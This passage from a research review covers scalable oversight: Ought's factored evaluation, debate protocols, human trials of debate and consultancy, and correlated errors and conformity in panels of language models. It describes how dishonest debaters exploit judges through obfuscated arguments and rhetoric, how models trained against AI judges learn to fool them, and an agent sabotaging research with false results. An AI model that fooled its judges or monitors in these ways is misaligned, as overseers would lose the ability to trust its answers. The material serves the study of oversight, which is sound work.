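4. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Some judges rated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotes. Others rated how likely the main claim was, assuming that all the subclaims were true.
5. The researchers combined the ratings for each step into one number and accepted the claim only if every step passed a threshold.

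In the last step, Ought applied a weakest-link rule to arguments of three depths. Judges saw the main claim alone at depth 0 and with quotes for and against it at depth 1. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and the average tree had 4.2 steps. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

At least four people rated each step, and the researchers used a chosen percentile of their ratings. If four judges gave a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail a threshold of 20%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. For each depth, the researchers looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%:

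| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The first two columns include two extra trees that had too few judgments at depth 2. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, and depth 0 did barely better, as we would expect from judges with no evidence. Depth 0 still has perfect precision, because its best settings accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. High precision on so few accepted claims is weak evidence. Depth 2's result is more impressive, because it accepted ten true claims and only one false one.

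### One sceptic out of thirty

The researchers chose these settings after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on them. Ought gives three examples for depth 2, and the counts below follow from its rates:

| Rating used for each step | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
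| 25th percentile | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With so few judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest rating anyone gave. The setting that reached an accuracy of 0.69 also used the 1st percentile, with a threshold of 23%, so one sceptical judge on one step could cause a whole argument to be rejected. Each tree had about 32 ratings. If every rating of a sound step had an independent 2.7% chance of falling below the threshold, 58% of sound arguments would be rejected. The study rejected the same share of true claims at that setting.

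Such a setting may not suit a study with more judges, because as more people rate a step, the average rating gets steadier but the lowest rating can only fall or stay the same.

Using a middle rating would be less fragile, but the judges leaned toward believing what they read. The average rating was above 50% on most steps, even for claims that the experts had judged false. Part of this may be justified, since a judge who has to assume that false subclaims are true can be right to rate the main claim as likely, but only 49 of the 207 steps involved such an assumption. At depth 0 the median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, so the lean probably came from the evidence that the experts selected.

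Adding judges and taking the median would only pass many of the same false steps more consistently. Relying on the most sceptical judge partly corrected for the judges' lean toward acceptance, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims.

### Why false claims got through

To find out what had gone wrong, Ought went through the errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It listed nine false claims that had passed, although its accuracy figures imply eight. There were two main causes, and each contributed to eight of the errors. Judges overlooked missing evidence, and single steps were still too complex. One false claim, slightly shortened, came with this argument:

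- The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached the world despite a ban in China.
  - The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
  - The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
  - The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
  - The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of the subclaims connects the excitement to the politics, although they look like good support. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges saw nothing that contradicted the claim, so they had to notice that a link was missing, much like the mechanics who saw a fault tree with branches removed. A rebutter who spotted the gap could reply only with quotes from the review, which couldn't directly show that the link was missing.

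Splitting the argument had separated this step from the review, but the step was still difficult because the judge had to compare four subclaims with a main claim that depended on its exact wording.

Quotes could also mislead without their context. Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature. The evidence that they were older, such as one being a college graduate, was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

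At the same settings, the method rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. For example, a reviewer can spend two paragraphs on scenes that make a film experimental without calling it experimental, and a few short quotes won't convey the overall effect. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 errors.

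Ought proposed letting rebutters make claims of their own, with supporting quotes, so that they could point out what was missing. It also suggested simpler steps, deeper trees, more practice and feedback for judges, and a second person to review each main claim. It had not yet tried any of these. Simpler steps and deeper trees give judges more chances to reject a true claim, so they would help only if simpler steps made judges much more reliable.

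### What 49 trees can show

The study collected thousands of judgments, but its accuracy figures are based on about fifty trees. The method was right about 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. The 95% interval for depth 2 is roughly 55% to 80%, which doesn't account for the settings having been chosen afterwards. A study would need more than 2,000 separate trees at each depth to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 65% accuracy from 69%, though perhaps fewer if it used the same trees for both depths. The results therefore give no real evidence that deeper trees work better, and Ought did not claim that they do.

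There is better evidence that people who see only single steps can catch some bad arguments. If the method had accepted claims regardless of their truth, a result as good as accepting ten true claims and one false one would occur less than one time in 500. That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers could search through many settings for one that separated true claims from false ones well.

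The study had design flaws that a larger sample would not have fixed. Ought's own employees wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited depth-2 trees. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text than depth-1 judges did. No comparison group read each whole argument at once, so the study can't show how much splitting the arguments reduced accuracy.

Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a regular contributor there, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-up. In a public Q&A in 2022, Ought said its findings had seemed brittle and highly dependent on the task. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether the method was at fault or they should have simplified the task further.

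### Language models take over the steps

By then Ought was using language models to do the steps. It had started in 2019 with GPT-2, an early model, which learned to split questions into parts. One example was which role an actress from another film plays in *Finding Nemo*. The system looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. Ought reported that the system answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

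Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, used stronger models to answer questions about research papers. A developer splits a task into steps, runs them on papers with known answers, finds the step that fails, and improves it. For example, to decide whether a medical trial used a placebo, the final version asks the model about each paragraph separately and then combines the answers. The "before" column gives the accuracy of a simpler method that picks out one relevant paragraph and answers from that:

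| Task | Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, but finer splitting accounts for only part of them. A rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94% of the time on the first task, with only two fewer trials correct than the model, but it was right just 10% of the time on the second. On the third task, about half of the gain came from showing the model worked examples. Adding a step that pruned the selected paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%.

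Correct answers to the subquestions don't guarantee a correct final answer, either. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, which looked only at questions where a model had answered every subquestion correctly. The models still got about 40% of those questions wrong.

The developers also knew the correct answers, so they could see when the whole process had failed and trace the failure to a step. Developers of an amplification scheme would often lack this advantage, because on a question that nobody can answer, they might not know that anything had gone wrong.

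These tasks came from Elicit, a research assistant that Ought had built. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had turned Elicit into a separate company and moved most of its staff there.

*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), from Elicit, returned to checking finished work. The method splits a summary into claims, has a model rate each claim against the source, and multiplies the ratings. It was tested on 4,000 cases from a benchmark of summaries, some with planted errors. With ChatGPT, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 63.3% when the model listed and checked all the claims in one go and 61.2% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-4, a stronger model, it was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for step-by-step reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting may help less as models improve, but two models are too few to establish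 a trend.

George and Stuhlmüller also had models revise their own summaries of research papers in response to the claim-by-claim criticism. The method found 45% fewer errors in GPT-4's summaries after revision. But the same method supplied the criticism and counted the errors, so some of the improvement may come from wording that the method is less likely to flag.

Non-expert contractors had struggled with this kind of checking, and their agreement on unsupported claims was only 38%. GPT-4 tended to err in the opposite direction from the film-review judges. When George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of its verdicts, they agreed every time it called a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it called one unsupported. A weakest-link rule using such a checker would let few false claims through, but would reject many sound summaries because of a single false alarm.

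## Human judges of AI answers: debate, assistance and systematic error

Ought's judges had to notice for themselves when an argument was missing a step. A debate gives that job to an opponent who wants to win and may know far more than the judge. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI was testing whether debate lets a judge get correct answers from experts in a field the judge does not know. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) reported the early work. A year later, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a problem the researchers could not fix.

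### Cheating that better rules could stop

The debaters were people arguing about physics problems, such as the behaviour of icebergs or of a ball on a string. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debater had many ways to confuse the judge, and the researchers changed the rules to counter them:

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Gave vague answers and steered away from weak points | Each side states its claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
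| Made true claims that were misleading together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of an ambiguous statement later on | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know where the debate went next |
| Returned to the same question again and again | Choosing the next point costs a small part of the debater's score |

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the third rule is really meant for AI debaters.

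Debaters who state probabilities need a further rule. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by scoring debaters on how much better one probability was than the other. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 when the event happens and loses about 5.3 when it doesn't, so the honest debater does better on average.

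### A flaw that neither side can find

None of these rules stopped what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion, with a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The honest debater presents such a test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of those two claims is false, but the honest debater cannot reliably say which without being able to find the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must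 contain a mistake somewhere.

A judge could learn to distrust this trick, because people know that factoring is much harder than testing. The physics debates had no such warning sign. A debater builds an obfuscated argument there by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, arguing for it, and then repeating the procedure. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, about five out of ten will be false, and the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The debater can then use the false subclaims to support the answer without knowing which ones are false.

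Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, so finding ten good steps raises the odds that the argument is sound by only about 1%. A long honest argument looks the same to the judge. One honest argument about physics contained around 30 claims when the researchers had worked out less than half of it. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

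Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose a false one. For that to happen, either the argument must be fairly short or a false conclusion must require many flaws. They expected iterated amplification to have the same limit, and believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something but be unable to explain why in steps a lay judge can check.

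### Asking for estimates instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and does not have to find the false one. The prover then has to show that the estimates are wrong, and the debate continues on a subclaim.

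In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator could give each step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, so the prover has not established its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to point to steps where 99.9% is clearly wrong, and it can't do that if it can't locate the flaw either.

However, an honest prover whose 1,000 steps were all correct would also lose under the same estimates, because the difference between 99.9% and 100% is too small to demonstrate. The guarantee for honest debaters therefore assumes stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Where this holds, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The protocol removes the dishonest debater's advantage by rejecting long, fragile arguments, but it still cannot tell the good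 ones from the bad. Its value depends on how many important questions have sturdier arguments, and a proof cannot establish that number.

### Debate against an adviser on a random side

In 2023 and 2024, three research groups compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the experimenters choose at random whether that answer is right or wrong. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with debate in all three comparisons, and many human judges made mistakes with consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

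Two later trials measured what people believed both before and after. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific developments, such as the 3D printing of human organs. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, and each judge read only one debate. The table shows how often judges were right:

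| Trial | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The adviser reduced accuracy most among people who began with mainstream views about COVID-19, from 63.4% to 55.9%. In the second trial, the debate group started well below chance and so had more room to improve. Its improvement was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate worked better than the adviser is weaker. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, and a final gap of 9 points between groups that small would arise by chance about one time in four. Together, the two trials are fairly good evidence that people judge more accurately after hearing both sides than after hearing one side chosen at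 random.

Carro and colleagues also tested what happens when several people judge the same debate. Discussing it afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so most of the groups' improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Majority votes did worse than the roughly 66% expected from three independent judges with that accuracy, but with only 72 groups the difference could be chance.

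### When a debater uses rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win by style. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits, and 369 people each judged one. In 64 of the debates, one side padded its speeches, used jargon, committed logical fallacies or tried to anchor the judge on early information. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

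These tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the side using it and turned none against that side, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training an AI system to win debates would also select for tricks that work, so the stronger tricks are the relevant ones.

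Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so this result compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder.

The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used a rhetorical trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Training judges to spot these tricks might therefore help, although judges identified the side only after giving their verdict, when it is easier to see bias in the side they had just rejected. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. A checklist might direct judges to such evidence, but nobody has tested that in these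 debates.

All these trials scored only the verdict, and on a question with two answers, a guess is right half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that few oversight studies check whether judges who reject a bad solution have found what is wrong with it. They published solutions in fields such as medicine and mathematics, with errors marked by experts, so that researchers can check this. The collection includes arguments that correctly call a computer program faulty but give the wrong reason. A judge who accepts such an argument is scored as correct but may well misjudge the next program.

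### An adviser who is usually right

A consultant on a random side is a weak rival for debate, because anyone who simply believes it is right only half the time. Real AI systems are usually right, and their users know it. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues put judges in that position. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For each question, participants went through these steps:

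1. They stated how likely each answer was to be correct.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". About half the participants also got six questions, written by the same model, to guide their research into whether it was right.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

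GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with research guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer unread. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the guidance runs from 3 percentage points worse to 1 point better. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did significantly worse, but there was no difference between the groups in the second wave of 39.

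The guidance was mediocre. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought on average only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among suggestions the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

On average, participants were more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant who found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

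On its own, that reasoning makes sense. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and research exposes one wrong answer in five but never casts doubt on a right one. Finding no problem should then raise their confidence to 79%, even if the answer happens to be wrong. But their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 63%, because it drops to zero whenever the research exposes one, whereas the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose.

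Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may also have trusted the model too little at first and then come to trust all its answers more, whether right or wrong. No group researched the questions without first seeing the model's answer, so the study can't separate these explanations. Participants' research had some value, since they moved less toward the model's wrong answers than toward its right ones.

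### Why an earlier result looked better

These findings seem to conflict with *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., Anthropic, 2022), which reports that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than both the model alone and people without help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the academic questions of MMLU, people who ended up with the right answer had taken fewer turns (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people had not talked to the model at all.

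This pattern fits a simple strategy in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, and so gets 55% right. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. With this strategy, the person gets 76% right, more than either would alone, without examining any arguments. But if the model is right 95% of the time and the person knows only 2% of the answers, the strategy gets 95.1% right. The person then adds almost nothing, and would not notice if the model began to deceive them.

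The number of turns doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. They found no such pattern on the experiment's other task, answering questions about a long story without time to read it all. People could hardly have known those answers beforehand, so the improvement there needs another explanation.

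In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered harder questions with help from an older model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who chatted with it 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers 73%. The last figure did not differ significantly from the model's.

Recchia and colleagues caution against generalizing from their null results to scalable oversight as a whole. They tested simple kinds of help, questions with two answers and non-expert judges, and did not test multi-turn debate. But they knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight protocol had beaten a leading model that chose its own side. The debate trials of 2025 and 2026 don't provide such a test, because the experimenters assigned the advisers their sides.

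A more capable adviser may not help either. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, cites an earlier finding that as advisers assigned to random sides became stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

### How much human error a debate can tolerate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developer would need to show that training has made the agent good at debate, that an agent good at debate is mostly honest, that it will stay honest once deployed, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Systematic human error threatens the second claim, because a debater can win by exploiting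 a judge's consistent mistakes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that models trained against an AI judge learn to fool it into giving high scores, and that adding a debate opponent reduces the problem.

Irving describes debate and amplification as shortcuts through a tree of human judgments too large to work through in full. If people are consistently wrong, even the full tree may give a dangerous answer, and a perfect shortcut would reach that same answer faster. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he proposed a way to make debate tolerate some of these errors.

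In this protocol, one debater defends a statement and the other attacks it. The protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction e of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The attacker may rewrite the judge's answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters play perfectly, the defender wins exactly when it has an argument that survives every such rewriting. It can't win through the judge's mistakes, because the attacker could correct them all.

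The rule favours arguments with many separate lines of evidence over those that rely on one long chain of steps. If e is 1% and the defender relies on a chain of 100 steps, the attacker can break the chain by rewriting one answer. But the defender still wins if it has so many separate lines of evidence that breaking them all would mean rewriting the answers to more than 1% of questions.

No real attacker could list its choices for every possible question in advance. Irving suggests saving a copy of the attacker at the start and asking it, each time a question comes up, whether to reject the judge's answer. Resetting the copy every time keeps its choices consistent. Organisers can test it on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. With e at 1%, it should reject about ten in a thousand. This scheme is hard to carry out because the copy must already have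 worked out a good strategy for the whole debate.

### Which questions the fraction refers to

People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet and on far more of the questions that trained debaters ask them. Suppose debaters learn to steer the argument so that half of their questions come from the 1% that people get wrong. The judge then answers half the questions in the debate incorrectly, even though the 1% figure was correct for ordinary questions. Modeling judge error as an attacker who can change only 1% of the answers in the debate doesn't cover this case.

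The organisers could instead measure the attacker's allowance on ordinary questions. The allowance would then cover all of the judge's errors, however often they came up. But if the debate is about an unusual subject, the allowance may also cover nearly every question in it, in which case even a truthful defender could never win.

Wei Dai, who had earlier questioned Ought's results, gave an extreme example of this. In his example, the judge is not a human but an oracle that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually halt, and the debate is about one program. The programs relevant to that one are a tiny fraction of all programs, so the attacker can rewrite every useful answer. The defender can then win only if it can prove its claim without the oracle. Similarly, a debate about an unusual tunnel design might draw on a tiny share of all the questions one could ask people.

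Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure e when nobody knows the right answers to the questions that matter. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes get a more accurate answer by spending longer on a question. This would give some idea of e if the organisers knew which distribution to sample from, which he thought would be hard to know. This method would still miss any error that the experts shared with ordinary judges.

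His other suggestion was to raise e until the system could no longer make progress on its task, and then lower it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". It gives the largest safety margin the task allows, but people's real error rate may still exceed that margin. In the halting example, e would end up almost at zero, leaving almost no protection.

Another partial remedy is to have several people judge each debate. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps if its members have different ones. If they share blind spots, voting can make the error worse, as in Condorcet's theorem when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

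## Panels of language models: copies that err together

Voudouris proposed countering a debater who exploits blind spots with a jury whose members have different blind spots. In iterated amplification, most of the jurors would be copies of the trained model. Debate training also needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers often use an AI judge. A panel in such a scheme consists of copies of one model, or of models that different companies trained on much of the same text.

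### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random picks would match a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies.

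Comparing models with random picks is a weak test, because some wrong options would tempt anybody. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On average, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than these estimates predicted, though some of the excess comes from questions that are hard for every model.

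For a panel, the correlation between errors is more useful, because the formula given earlier converts it into an equivalent number of independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two AI answers was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers probability forecasts on 568 questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough estimates of quantities by 15 small models.

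| Panel | Source | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 30 estimates, different small models | *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.59 | 1.7 |
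| 30 estimates, one small model | *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The effect on accuracy can be large. The majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right on 72% of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right about 92% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. With independent errors, it would have been right 98% of the time.

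Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of this. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and three judges each make independent errors on 5% of items. On most of the mislabelled items, all three judges would be correct but marked wrong. Each would score about 92%, and their recorded errors would have a correlation of 0.33 even though their real errors are uncorrelated. So the figure of 0.56 for the strongest models is probably too high, though answer-key mistakes would have to be common to explain all of it. These mistakes matter much less for weak judges, who make far more errors of their own.

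Comparisons with people are even less reliable. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people is worth four to six independent judges on the same items, but used the majority answer of 100 people as the answer key, so an error that most people shared counted as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from an earlier study, not from its own 568 questions.

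Agreement between models is stronger evidence that they are right when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and 6 of 198 hard science questions. Two of those six were grading mistakes. In one of the others, all four models answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536 because they made the same assumption when setting up a counting problem, whereas arithmetic errors would have produced different answers.

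The result was much worse on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Discussion or a plain vote

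Developers often have several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, though usually no copy is assigned a side to defend and there is no separate judge. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested it with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. Most of the gain over a single copy came from having five answers to count. With Qwen2.5-7B, one copy was right 72.1% of the time on average, a vote among five copies 76.9%, and the best form of discussion 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

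The Qwen result is distorted by one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best form of discussion scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote averages 73.2% and discussion 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points.

Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, discussion does not help on average. Suppose a model's belief is like an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and the model adds a matching ball for each answer it reads. A peer with the same belief gives the right answer 60% of the time. After one reply, the share of right balls is 7/11 with probability 0.6 and 6/11 with probability 0.4, which averages 60%. The share can rise or fall in a particular discussion, but its expected value stays the same. The proof treats each reply as a bare vote, so it leaves open whether the reasons in a reply can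 help.

Discussion also gives each model more time to think, so experiments in 2026 controlled for this when testing whether discussion helps. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three rounds of discussion among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers, for 23 small models. Discussion had no advantage on any task, and voting scored 2.3 points higher on common-sense questions. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), the majority answer was initially right on 76.2% of 4,900 questions. This rose to 77.35% both when agents read each other's reasoning and when each reconsidered alone, but the discussions used 57% more text.

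Discussion also affected how far agreement could be trusted. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, put 2,400 questions to groups of three copies of a model. On questions with known answers, discussion raised accuracy over the first vote by about one percentage point for two of the three models tested, and by less for the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after discussion than after the copies reconsidered alone. After twelve rounds, the three copies were equivalent to roughly one independent voter. An organiser who accepts unanimous answers and sends the rest to a person would therefore let more errors through after a discussion than before it.

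The results are better when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chat in groups of three until they agreed on an answer. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar, the average of a group's first answers was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the answer it agreed on was off by a factor of 2.5. Discussion was also more accurate than averaging when the models rated research papers, looked for sabotage in an AI agent's work, and forecast World Cup results. In the sabotage task, the agreed answers were more accurate than the averages in 19 of 25 cases.

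Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussing the jars or the papers. They had the same chance to think further as the mixed groups, so extra computation does not explain the mixed groups' gains. In three of the four tasks, though, one model's own answers beat those of the mixed groups. Google's model was the best of the three at jars and football but the weakest on papers and sabotage, so an organiser could not have known in advance which model to trust.

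Carro and colleagues gave their debates to panels of three to seven AI judges as well as to people. Neither voting nor deliberation significantly improved the AI panels' accuracy, even with more judges. When all the judges were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority did, even when the correct judges had reported more confidence. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models.

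### Conforming to a wrong majority

In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer. Many went along with it, but far fewer did when one actor dissented. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time when six peers agreed on a wrong answer and 32.6% when only three did.

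In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open models faced a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer. On average, they abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions where they had to recall a fact without options.

Size makes a difference. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) covers twelve models, each of which saw answers from seven peers. An ally is a peer who does not give the majority's wrong answer. The table shows how often the models conformed:

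| Allies among the seven peers | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

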